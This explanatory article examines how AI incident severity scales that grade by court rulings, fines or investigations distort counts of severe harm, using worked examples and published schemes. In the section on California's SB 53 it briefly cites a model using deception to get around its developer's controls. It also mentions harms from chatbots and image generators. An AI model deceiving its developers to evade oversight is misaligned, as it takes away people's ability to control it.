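# When institutional response stands in for harm in AI incident severity scales

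## What does it mean to grade an AI harm by institutional response?

People who record the harm that AI systems do usually grade it, to distinguish a death, for example, from an offensive chatbot reply. The grade comes from a severity scale, a set of ordered levels with criteria for each. A criterion can describe what happened to the people harmed, or what a court, a regulator or some other institution did about it afterwards. The institutional response may not match the severity of the harm.

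Suppose Marta and Joseph live in different countries and both depend on housing benefit. Their benefits offices use the same kind of fraud-detection model, which wrongly flags them both. Their payments stop for eight months, they fall behind on the rent, and they lose their homes. The data protection authority in Marta's country investigates and fines the firm that supplied the model, but nobody investigates in Joseph's country. A scale that grades the loss puts both cases on the same level, while a scale whose upper levels require a fine or a ruling puts Marta's case near the top and Joseph's near the bottom, even though they suffered the same harm.

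### Incidents, databases and grades

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, or in which someone alleges that it did. As of July 2025, the field had no consensus on the definition, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It requires the harm to have happened, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". Other definitions include near misses.

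An incident database collects these events, mostly from public sources. One of the most prominent is the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public and has editors review them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out its rules. Editors record publicly documented allegations without ruling on whether each is true. One incident can have many source documents, and editors normally add a later lawsuit or regulator's decision to the existing record instead of opening a new one. The guide also uses a separate term, "incident response", for whatever people do because of the incident, such as investigation, compensation or litigation. The fine in Marta's country would therefore add a fact to the record of her incident without making the incident bigger.

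Severity means how bad the harm was for the people who suffered it, based on how many there were, how deeply they were harmed, how long the harm lasted and how far it could be reversed. Scales divide severity in different ways. The OECD's scale runs from hazard through incident and serious incident to disaster. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to grade incidents from the AI Incident Database in thirteen categories of harm, each with five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic".

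Several groups rely on the results. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the OECD's common reporting form, designed with governments and national authorities in mind. Severity is one of only seven mandatory fields out of 29. Companies assign severity levels to alerts to decide which team handles them. Sometimes a legal duty depends on the class of harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's AI Act requires firms to report a "serious incident" within two days if it causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days if it involves a death, and fifteen days otherwise. Insurers can use incident information to estimate risks, and researchers can use it to find new ones.

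These readers want different things. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems meant for safety learning, which aims to prevent future harms, from systems meant to hold companies responsible for past ones. They found that systems with both goals are rare because the goals often call for opposite designs. Marta's fine matters to someone asking whether the supplier was held responsible for its model. But someone setting priorities for preventing AI harms needs to know what happened to both households, which the fine does not reliably show.

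### What an ordered level can tell

A severity scale only puts incidents in order. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but that doesn't make it twice as bad, and the step from 1 to 2 need not match the step from 4 to 5. Relabeling the levels of a five-level scale as 1, 2, 5, 20 and 100 keeps their order, so the new labels are as good as the old ones. Suppose one city had an incident at the second level and another at the fourth, while a second city had two at the third. Under the old labels, both cities average 3. Under the new ones, the first city averages 11 and the second averages 5, so the average depends on the choice of labels and doesn't measure harm.

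The number of incidents at the fourth level or above is the same under either numbering, which is a good reason to report severity as a count of cases at or above a given level. A count is safer than an average in this respect, but misgrading can still distort it. If a response criterion drops Joseph's case from level 4 to level 2, the case disappears from the count of severe incidents, whereas it would lower an average only a little.

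Grades also can't be compared across kinds of harm. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes an early version of the scale behind the MIT tracker and does not claim that levels in different categories are equivalent. A 4 for privacy and a 4 for physical injury are each high within their own category, but not necessarily equally severe.

### Why anyone would grade by response

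A response criterion is a rule in a severity scale that sets the level by what a court, regulator, hospital, employer or other institution does after a harm, instead of by the harm itself. Such a rule uses the institutional response as a proxy for severity. A proxy is something people record in place of what they want to measure, usually because it is easier to get. For example, exam marks are a proxy for learning, and hospital admissions are a proxy for illness.

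There is a decent case for grading an AI harm by institutional response, because severity is hard to judge from the press reports that most incident records are based on. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and concluded that uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable, including about how far the harm reached. One of their cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. The editors could not say precisely when the incident began or when its harms ended.

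Grading from text has its own errors. Spot checks of Mylius's language-model tool suggested that its grades differed from a human's by one or two points for about a fifth of incidents, with more disagreement in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers. Mylius also found that commentary in the original reports contributed to errors, so the tool's severity step receives only a structured list of the reported harms. By contrast, two graders will nearly always agree on whether a regulator issued a fine. The officials who issued it may also have seen evidence that no journalist saw, and it is reasonable to expect that worse harms draw official attention more often than trivial ones.

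But agreement between graders doesn't make their grades accurate. Two graders can agree that nobody fined anyone in Joseph's country and both be wrong about how much harm Joseph suffered. A proxy is useful for comparison when it tracks what it stands for in the same way everywhere, and a fine depends on many things besides the harm.

### Three forms of response criterion

A response criterion can take three forms, which differ in how much they depend on institutions. Scale writers can slip from one form to another by changing a word or two.

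**An official action was taken.** An official action is an institutional response by a court or regulator, such as an investigation, ruling, fine or recall. For example, a scale might put an incident at level 4 if "a regulator has opened a formal investigation". The regulator decides whether this condition is met, and the grader only looks up the answer. The action may come years after the harm. Until then, "no action" could mean that an authority is still working on the case, has closed it or never heard of it. A grader who recorded Marta's case in the month she lost her home would have given it the same low grade as Joseph's.

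**The harm would need an institutional response.** Here the rule asks what the harm called for: an injury "requiring hospital treatment", say, or a failure that "would warrant regulatory intervention". The grader decides, and can do so as soon as the facts of the harm are clear, because nobody has to have acted. Marta and Joseph get the same grade. In this form the institution serves as a yardstick. An injury that needs surgery is worse than one that needs a bandage, whether or not there is a surgeon within reach. The price is a judgement about need, and graders who are used to active regulators may see a need for intervention where others would not. The wording is fragile too, because a grader who has only hospital records to go on can easily read "needed treatment" as "received treatment", and then the rule has turned into a test of what an institution did. (A rule can also set the harm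 against the capacity to respond. Perset and Aranda define an AI disaster partly as one that may exceed a society's "capacity to cope", and there weak institutions push the grade up.)

**A law was broken.** This differs from an official action because a firm can break the law without anyone enforcing it. Under the EU's AI Act, one ground for calling an incident "serious" is the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Only a court, or a regulator whose decision survives appeal, can settle whether that happened, and such a ruling comes years later, if at all. Yet the firm has to report within fifteen days, so in practice it must make a provisional judgment about its own conduct. A database editor working from news articles has to make a similar judgment with less information.

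The answer also depends on which laws exist. If Joseph's country has no law restricting automated benefit decisions, the benefits office may have broken no rule, even though Joseph has lost his home. Better enforcement would not correct that grade. The form based on law therefore fails because the rules cover too little, while the form based on official action fails because nobody applies them.

### From harm to ruling

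An official action depends on several earlier steps. Before the authority could fine the supplier, Marta had to notice that something had harmed her, blame someone for it and complain, and somebody had to hear the complaint. The authority then had to investigate, find a breach and publish its decision, because a grader can't look up a confidential one. Joseph's case could have stopped at any of these steps, and the lack of a ruling doesn't show which.

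The early steps have well-known names in the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) calls them naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is seeing an experience as an injury. Blaming is attributing the injury to the fault of a person or organisation, which makes it a grievance. Claiming is voicing the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses, or stalls for long enough, there is a dispute, and courts usually have no role before then.

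Felstiner and colleagues use asbestos as their running example. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. While they thought so, they saw no injury to complain about, however damaged their lungs were. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation claims only once workers saw their condition as a problem. Felstiner and colleagues suspect that naming may be the critical step, and that how much people in a society dispute may depend more on what they first perceive as an injury than on any later decision.

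AI harms could stall there. Joseph may assume that he filled in a form wrongly, and Felstiner and colleagues note that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as injurious or to voice a grievance. He may never learn that a model flagged him. With some harms, no single person has anything to name. Paeth and colleagues describe effects that spread over thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them.

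Only a small fraction of injurious experiences become disputes, and Felstiner and colleagues hold that most of the rest drop out early. They cite earlier studies for the small fraction, but they offer a framework rather than new data and give no figures for how many drop out at each step. If they are right, improving enforcement may not repair a response criterion, because more staff for the regulator in Joseph's country would help people who had already complained rather than those who dropped out earlier. Felstiner and colleagues make the same point about "access to justice" reforms such as legal aid and small claims courts, which may widen inequality by serving those who have got as far as a dispute.

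Cases drop out at the later steps too, and not only the weak ones. Lawyers talk clients out of small consumer claims, sometimes for fear of offending businesses that might hire them. According to Felstiner and colleagues, regulators and prosecutors may seek out cases that advance a policy or justify a bigger budget, discourage cases when they are short of staff, and prefer those that add to the agency's prestige. An official action therefore partly reflects what an agency wanted to work on that year. Kritzer extends this approach to the lawsuit itself, which he treats as a series of stages with barriers between them.

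The path is less orderly than a list of steps suggests. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use or refer to the naming, blaming and claiming framework, criticises the framework as too linear and gives more weight to the surrounding institutions and to other people who become involved. Regulators can also open a case without waiting for a complaint, but they still depend partly on what people in the affected population have noticed and resented.

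An institutional response can also prompt people to report earlier harms. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme about a woman who won damages after police strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop. After the broadcast, hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. A record of official actions made the day before would have shown one successful claim. The other women had already been searched by then, but they became willing to speak about it only after the broadcast.

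Similarly, an AI incident enters a database only after a journalist, a researcher or a member of the public reports it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns on its overview page, *How is AI harming us?*, that voluntary reporting gives its set of 1,600 classified incidents some degree of sampling bias. If Joseph tells nobody, his case will be missing from the record, whatever severity scale is used. Even if a local newspaper writes about him and the record includes his eviction and eight months without income, a scale based on official action will still grade the case low.

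## Which AI severity schemes refer to courts, regulators or legal breach?

Several published severity schemes for AI incidents refer to courts, regulators or laws, but no major one sets a level by whether a court has ruled or a regulator has issued a fine. A scale that ranks Marta above Joseph purely because an authority acted in her country is an extreme case. Some of the less direct references in published schemes could still give the two households different ratings.

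*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 candidate criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They come from a review of AI regulation, incident databases and older reporting systems in fields such as public health and finance. The list includes the severity of the harm, its reversibility, the size of the affected population and the intent behind the incident, but no ruling, fine or official investigation.

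### Scales that describe the harm

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave a harm-based scale to 272 experts who were estimating how much damage 24 AI risks would do over five years. It has ten categories of harm and five levels. It draws on Mylius's scale and on a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. MIT FutureTech, a research group, reprints the full wording. A court or a regulator would be most at home in these three categories:

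| Level | Differential treatment | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, up to "noticeable bias" | None, up to "limited restrictions" | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | "Clear to systemic discrimination" | "Significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands" | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | "Widespread to institutionalized discrimination" | "Major to widespread rights violations affecting thousands" | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
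| 4 Severe | "Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions" | Systematic violations, up to near-total suppression, for hundreds of thousands to millions | Breach of identifiable data on over 1 million people, up to "societal-level privacy collapse" |
| 5 Catastrophic | "Systemic oppression at global scale" | "Complete rights abolition to global human rights catastrophe" | "Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy" |

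Neither these cells nor those for the other seven categories mention a court, regulator, ruling or fine. The privacy levels depend mostly on numbers. The rights levels use numbers too, but "thousands" appears at both levels 2 and 3, so the grader has to tell "severe restrictions" from "major" violations. The discrimination levels have no numbers, and "systemic" appears at levels 2, 4 and 5. A grader who can't decide between two such adjectives may well look for a ruling, especially as "violation" and "discrimination" are also legal terms. The institutional response would then affect the grade even though the rubric leaves it out.

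A scale can also rate Marta and Joseph equally and still show little about how badly each was harmed. If each lost $900 a month for eight months, the rubric would class the $7,200 loss as negligible, as it does any direct financial loss under $10,000. Its upper levels are for harms to whole populations, so a single eviction rates near the bottom wherever it happens. Saeri and colleagues chose the rubric as the best they could find, but warn that its levels may not match across categories. For example, they suggest that an irreversible authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths rated at the same level.

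The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades real incidents with an extended version of this scale. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker keeps the ten categories and adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know and how they come to know it) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The ten-category version does not mention courts or regulators, but the wording of the current scale may differ.

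In the version that Mylius described in 2025, the language model summarised each incident and listed its harms in one call, then rated those harms in a second. The tool also stored a short reason for every decision so that people could trace mistakes. Spot checks found more of the one- or two-point errors in categories that depend on wording, including rights and discrimination, and two points separate Minor from Severe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, and promises an article on the subject. Its overview page still describes a systematic validation study as unfinished.

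The tracker's "Negligible" label includes incidents with no reported harm of a given type, so for privacy it covers a trivial breach, an incident that had nothing to do with privacy, and a large breach that no report mentioned. People often learn how many records leaked because an authority investigated. If nobody investigates, reports may not mention the harm and the tracker will show "Negligible". Institutional response can therefore affect the rating even though the scale has no criterion for it.

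Analysts can separate some of this out with an export of the tracker's data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes an export of 1,498 incidents, with separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the tool inferred from the incident information, for each of ten types of harm. The ratings take six values, from 0 to 5, but the scale has five levels, so analysts would need to check whether a missing harm is recorded as 0 or 1.

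An older CSET severity scale has separate ratings for minor harm and missing information. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines five levels, from "Negligible" for a minor inconvenience to "Critical" for events that killed or nearly killed many people, or that seriously disrupted financial, property, social or political interests at national or global scale. Near misses count the same as actual harm. Annotators could also choose "Unclear/unknown", which they did for 16 of about 100 incidents, while they marked 46 as negligible. They recorded the laws under which someone might be liable in a separate field, which didn't affect the severity level. CSET's next set of fields has annotators decide whether the incident violated human rights, civil liberties, civil rights or democratic norms, and the definition doesn't mention a ruling.

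### Legal breach in official definitions

Legal breach appears mostly in official definitions of a serious incident. Such a definition works as a two-level scale that separates serious events, which somebody has to report, from all others.

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act gives four grounds for calling an incident serious. Three of them describe harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. Point (c) is "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". It describes a breach of the law rather than its effect on people and, unlike the other three, doesn't include the word "serious".

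The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* limits point (c) to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", meaning rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission argues for this limit on the grounds that firms only have to report serious incidents. The guidance's examples are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods or with certain names, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. None of these examples involves a ruling. In effect, the Commission has added a harm threshold to a legal test, although it gives no number for "large scale".

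The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), published on 26 September 2025, gave August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty. The guidance was a consultation draft, and a final text may differ.

On the draft's reading, Marta's eviction alone would not be reportable under point (c), even if it broke EU law. The supplier would have to look at everyone its model had wrongly flagged. The Commission uses a single wrongly refused loan to illustrate how an AI system can cause harm indirectly, but one refusal would fall short of the same threshold. The Commission's reason for the threshold is partly institutional, since without a filter authorities could receive a stream of reports that require no action or attention from them.

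A legal breach can also shorten the reporting deadline. The Act gives firms two days instead of fifteen to report a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms collective interests across several member states. The European Commission adds that the event must first qualify as a serious incident. For AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, only point (c) triggers a report under the Act.

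Much depends on point (c), but firms may be unable to apply it. Gomez and colleagues point out that before it can work as a trigger, someone has to list the relevant obligations, decide what would infringe each one, and identify signs of infringement that a developer can see in its own data. They also object to "serious harm to a person's health" because developers have no measurable threshold for seriousness. Removing the legal wording would therefore not make the definition easy to use.

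The OECD's definition can more easily include cases like Joseph's. Under it, an AI incident can involve "violations of human rights or a breach of obligations under the applicable law" that protects fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. Because the two are joined by "or", a grader can find that the decision violated Joseph's human rights even if his country has no law on automated benefit decisions.

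A violation or breach must itself be serious to count as a serious AI incident under this ground. Perset and Aranda present their classes as a ranking by severity of harm, but how serious a breach is can differ from how much harm it does. A firm may knowingly ignore its legal duties and hurt almost nobody, while a thousand people can lose their homes because of an honest mistake in a benefits model.

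California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, does not include rights violations in its definition of a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of incident it covers: death or bodily injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition. The definition does not depend on what a court or regulator does, but it leaves out many harms. Gomez and colleagues report that SB 53 sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They note that a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would meet neither threshold.

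They prefer the approach of DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. Its thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in two or more member states, and more than €100,000 in costs. A firm can check all of these without waiting for a legal finding.

### Levels based on the response a harm needs

The clearest case of a scale that uses institutions as a yardstick comes from work on language model outputs, not incidents. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, built a dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs for training safer models. Human annotators and AI labelled the pairs for 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. Each level has a description of the impact and another of the "response measures":

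- **Minor:** slight discomfort or limited social impact, with no law broken. Simple personal measures are enough.
- **Moderate:** noticeable damage, possibly including the death of individuals, and possibly a breach of law. It "requires government or professional agency intervention".
- **Severe:** harm to groups, with large-scale casualties, losses or environmental damage. It requires national or international resources.

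The annotators were grading text and imagining what it might lead to, so no institution could have acted. This makes the scale safer than one based on recorded official actions, but it still relies on assumptions about what governments do. The examples of moderate harm include "organized unauthorized medium-scale protests" and the disclosure of information that undermines "government credibility". Countries differ on whether a protest needs permission and whether the police have to step in. In these examples, a severity level based on needed intervention partly measures what a government objects to.

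The copyright example goes further. Its moderate level describes businesses "facing lawsuits" over their use of unauthorised material, and it has no severe level. If that wording is taken literally, a firm that copies the same material without being sued has no obvious place on the scale. This is the closest any of these schemes comes to grading by official action, but the example illustrates the level rather than defining it, and rights holders, not officials, start such lawsuits.

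Ji and colleagues also gave a different version of the scale to the model that generated questions. In that version, moderate harm needs only "some intervention and recovery measures", and the definition omits the government. Severe harm may involve "the declaration of emergencies", which is an action officials take. Anyone who uses the scale for real incidents would need to choose one version and define "requires" precisely.

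The European Commission's draft list of serious harms to health could also make severity depend on whether a person received treatment. One item is "a condition necessitating hospitalisation". Another is medical or surgical intervention to prevent a life-threatening illness or injury, or a temporary or permanent impairment of the body, with "professional medical care" as an example. If a grader takes "intervention" to mean care that the patient received, a person with no access to a doctor could meet the first criterion but not the second.

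### Penalties as harms and investigations as discounts

Some schemes record official action separately from severity. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, propose a 30-field record for AI failures in sectors such as telecommunications and energy. Its severity field has four levels that describe outages, from brief slowdowns to nationwide failures. A separate field records "Legal/Regulatory Harm", which they define as "any legal or regulatory consequences arising from the incident", such as fines for breaching the EU's data protection law.

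A fine is bad for the firm that pays it, but it doesn't harm Marta, who might even welcome it. The new schema lists it as a type of harm alongside physical, psychological and human rights harm. It also gives penalties for non-compliance as an example of economic harm, so a single fine could fill two fields. If a researcher counted types of harm per incident, Marta's record would show up to two more than Joseph's, both of them consequences for the supplier.

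The AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, separates legal and regulatory harm from harm to individuals, society and the environment. Agarwal and Nene's comparison of databases shows that it lists the former under "internal harms", along with reputational, operational and financial harm, and the latter as "external". Their own schema keeps a category for legal and regulatory harm but doesn't divide harms into internal and external.

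The status of an investigation can also lower a severity score. In *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification* (2026), Singh proposes a formula for AI security incidents. It starts from the worst harm present and adds half the combined weight of the others, up to a cap, so that many small harms can't add up to a grave one. It then adds points for the circumstances of the attack, with each further factor adding less, and scales the result by the number of people affected or the spread of the damage, whichever gives the larger multiplier. The last adjustment can lower the score but never raise it, depending on how confident investigators are about who was responsible, the quality of the evidence and the status of the investigation.

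This stops an investigation from inflating a score, but lowering the score of an uninvestigated case has the same effect on comparisons as raising the score of an investigated one. Suppose Marta's and Joseph's cases both start at 80 points. If hers keeps all 80 because an authority has finished its inquiry, and his is multiplied by 0.7 because nobody opened one, his score falls to 56. The formula then records doubt about what happened as a smaller harm. How much this matters depends on whose investigation counts. In a security incident it will often be the firm's own, so the score depends more on the firm's diligence than on any regulator's.

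The schemes differ in what they would do with the two households:

| Scheme | Where institutions or law come in | Marta and Joseph |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-category rubric (MIT FutureTech) | Nowhere in the wording | Same grade, probably low |
| CSETv0 (AI Incident Database) | Separate field for relevant laws | Same grade |
| EU AI Act, point (c) (European Commission) | Breach of EU law, on a large scale in the draft guidance | Depends on whether EU law applies and how many others the model flagged |
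| OECD definitions (Perset and Aranda) | Human rights violation or breach of applicable law | Same if the grader uses human rights, possibly different if the grader uses local law |
| SB 53 (Sidhu and colleagues) | No reference to official action | Neither counts |
| Output severity levels (Ji and colleagues) | Response that the harm requires | Same if the grader judges need alike in both countries |
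| Infrastructure schema (Agarwal and Nene) | Legal consequences as a type of harm | Same severity, but more harms recorded for Marta |
| Security scoring formula (Singh) | Investigation status can lower the score | Joseph may score lower |

### Regulators' reactions as a check on the scale

Official action can also influence a scale through the people who evaluate it. Gomez and colleagues tested a flowchart of eight criteria on ten incidents. Its severity criterion requires level 4 or above on a five-level scale. The flowchart escalated five incidents for international coordination, produced alerts for two and discarded three.

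Two of the incidents only narrowly escalated. In one, thousands of people used the image generator of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised pictures of real people, including minors, without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other concerned psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI had disclosed that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Both incidents scored level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine categories. They escalated only because another criterion let the assessors group many small cases with a common cause and grade the total.

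Gomez and colleagues present the level 3 grades as a gap in the scale, partly on the evidence that "regulatory responses clearly treated" the harm as severe. Here the regulatory response is an outside standard for checking the level rather than a criterion for setting it, and by that standard the level looks too low.

Gomez and colleagues' stronger evidence is that psychological distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity don't fit the scale's descriptions, and that the numbers involved are very large. Both points would hold even if no regulator had reacted. The regulatory response is weaker evidence because both incidents involved famous products and drew worldwide attention, which could bring regulators in at almost any level of harm. Rechecking a grade is still reasonable when officials treat a "Substantial" harm as an emergency, but a lack of official response is no reason to leave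 a grade alone. If designers keep adjusting a scale until it agrees with regulators, they will end up grading by institutional response without having written that criterion into the scale. Gomez and colleagues don't propose that, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the ten incidents differently.

### The case for response criteria

The best reason to include official action in a severity scale is that officials can uncover evidence. Gomez and colleagues argue that for most types of AI incident, developers hold almost all the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it. A journalist may know that a model wrongly flagged one person, but a regulator with legal powers can ask for the logs and discover that it flagged 40,000 others. Court proceedings also give the firm a chance to respond and can test whether the AI system caused the harm, which press reports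 often leave unclear.

This matters most for harms that are hard to see. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates tangible harm from intangible harm, which can't be observed directly or has no physical effect. Data on tangible harm is more consistent and less noisy. A civil rights violation leaves nothing like broken bones for an editor to count, so a judgment that it happened may be the firmest evidence available.

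Official actions are also public and easy to code. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), researchers used a language model to sort responses to AI incidents into categories across three datasets. In one dataset, the model found 1,113 cases of court or law enforcement intervention and 1,209 of regulatory, policy or legal mandates. Two people then labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of labels two coders shared by the total number of different labels they had used between them, so a coder who chose "investigation" and "court" would score one half against a coder who chose only "investigation". The model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. This is encouraging for automated coding, but the disagreement between the two people shows that classifying responses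 takes some interpretation once the categories go beyond whether there was a fine.

The publisher of a small database also takes a legal risk by naming a company and calling an incident "Severe", because the rating may look like the publisher's own accusation. Reporting that a court ruled against the company is safer, and many countries give some legal protection to fair reports of court proceedings. Editors can reduce the risk in other ways, such as attributing each allegation to its source, but a volunteer project with no lawyer has reason to prefer findings that somebody else has already made.

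These advantages all concern how well someone can establish, code or publish a fact, but a ruling may not show how severe an incident was. A court can hold a firm liable without working out how many people it hurt. A fine can depend on the firm's turnover or its cooperation with the authority, so two firms that cause the same losses may pay very different amounts. When an investigation does uncover the 40,000 other people, their number should raise the grade, whether or not the regulator imposes a fine.

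## How does grading by official action distort the count of severe harms?

If a scale reserves its upper levels for incidents that drew official action, its count of severe harms depends on how often authorities act as well as on how much harm there was. A country with more severe harm than another can have a lower count if its authorities act much less often.

### The response probability

The response probability, r, is the chance that a harm of a given severity draws an official action within a given time. It is the product of the chances of passing each step from harm to ruling:

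r = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that the harmed person recognises the harm and blames someone for it, and p₂ is the chance that they then complain to a body with the power to act. p₃ is the chance that this body investigates the complaint, and p₄ is the chance that the investigation ends in a published action. Each chance applies only to cases that passed the previous step, so p₃ is a share of complaints, not of all harms. The multiplication therefore holds even when the steps influence each other, as when people don't complain to an authority because it never investigates. Real systems may have more steps, and a regulator that opens cases without a complaint raises r by adding a second path to an action.

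If a country has N severe harms, a scale based on official action will record about N × r of them. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the harm and blames someone (p₁) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Complains (p₂) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Authority investigates (p₃) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Investigation ends in a published action (p₄) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Response probability (r) | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
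| Severe harms | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Severe harms on record | 50 | 6 |

Country B has four times as many severe harms as Country A, but A's recorded count is eight times B's. Each of B's four chances is only moderately lower than A's, by factors of about 1.7, 4, 2.5 and 2, but these multiply, so a severe harm in B is about 33 times less likely to be recorded than one in A. B would need more than 33,000 severe harms for its recorded count to match A's.

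Raising enforcement in B to A's level would not correct the ranking. If B's authority became as likely as A's to investigate a complaint and to finish with a published action, r would rise to 0.0075 and B's count to 30. That is still below A's 50, because 97% of the severe harms in B never lead to a complaint.

Grading by official action can also distort trends within one country. Suppose A cuts its severe harms from 1,000 to 800 and, in the same year, hires more investigators, raising the chance of an investigation from 0.5 to 0.8. Then r rises from 0.05 to 0.08, and the scale records 64 severe harms instead of 50. Severe harms have fallen by 20%, but the recorded count has risen by 28%, so a newspaper could reasonably report that A's AI systems are getting more dangerous.

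Small counts also vary by chance. If B's expected count is 6, chance alone would put the actual count between 2 and 11 in most years. A drop from 9 to 4 would be weak evidence that B was getting safer, even if its institutions had not changed.

### What can a grader infer from silence?

A grader with a single incident to assess has a different problem, which is how far an official action, or the lack of one, should change the chance that the harm was severe. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. It needs the share of all incidents that are severe, the chance of an action for a severe incident (r), and the chance of an action for any other incident. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of incidents are severe, that r is 0.05, and that authorities act on 0.5% of the rest. Then:

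P(severe | action) = (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.005) ≈ 0.71

In an example with 1,000 incidents, 200 are severe. Authorities act on 10 of the severe incidents and 4 of the other 800. So 10 of the 14 incidents with an official action are severe (71%), as are 190 of the 986 without one (19%). The table compares this with a country whose authorities act on 80% of severe harms.

| Out of 1,000 incidents, 200 of them severe | r = 0.05 | r = 0.8 |
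|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents with an action | 10 | 160 |
| Other incidents with an action | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of severity after an action | 71% | 98% |
| Chance of severity after silence | 19% | 5% |

Official action is good evidence of severe harm in both countries, but its absence is informative only where authorities usually act. When r is 0.8, the absence of action lowers the chance that an incident is severe from 20% to 5%, so a grader who relied on it would seldom be wrong. When r is 0.05, it lowers the chance only to 19%, which is hardly a reason to change a grade. A response criterion treats inaction the same way in both countries. In the country with the low r, graders using it would rate 14 incidents as severe, be right about 10 of them, and miss 190 other severe incidents.

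The fine in Marta's country gives a grader good reason to look for serious harm, but the lack of a fine in Joseph's country is almost no reason to think that the harm to Joseph was minor.

An official action is good evidence of severity only if authorities pursue severe harms at a higher rate than mild ones. In the example, they are ten times as likely to act on a severe harm. If an authority with little money chose cases that were cheap to prove, it might act on 0.5% of mild harms and only 0.15% of severe ones. Learning that it had acted would then lower the chance that a harm was severe from 20% to 7%. Such a case may be unusual, but an authority that chooses cases for publicity or an easy win will push the figure down.

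*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a machine learning paper on predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, describes "selective labels" as outcomes that are available only for cases on which somebody made an earlier decision. A hospital learns whether a patient had the disease only if a doctor ordered the test, and that decision depends on the patient, the doctor's judgement and the resources available. The paper relates this to "verification bias", described by Begg and Greenes in 1983, in which a diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is because only some patients go on to have the definitive test. Grading harm by official response introduces a cruder error than either, because it counts incidents that drew no response as not severe, which is like recording untested patients as healthy.

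### When comparisons survive

Even if the response probability r is low, rankings, ratios and trends stay accurate when r is the same for everything being compared, apart from the extra noise in small counts. If r were 0.05 in both countries, the scale would record 50 severe harms for A and 200 for B. Both totals would be far too low, but B's would still be four times A's.

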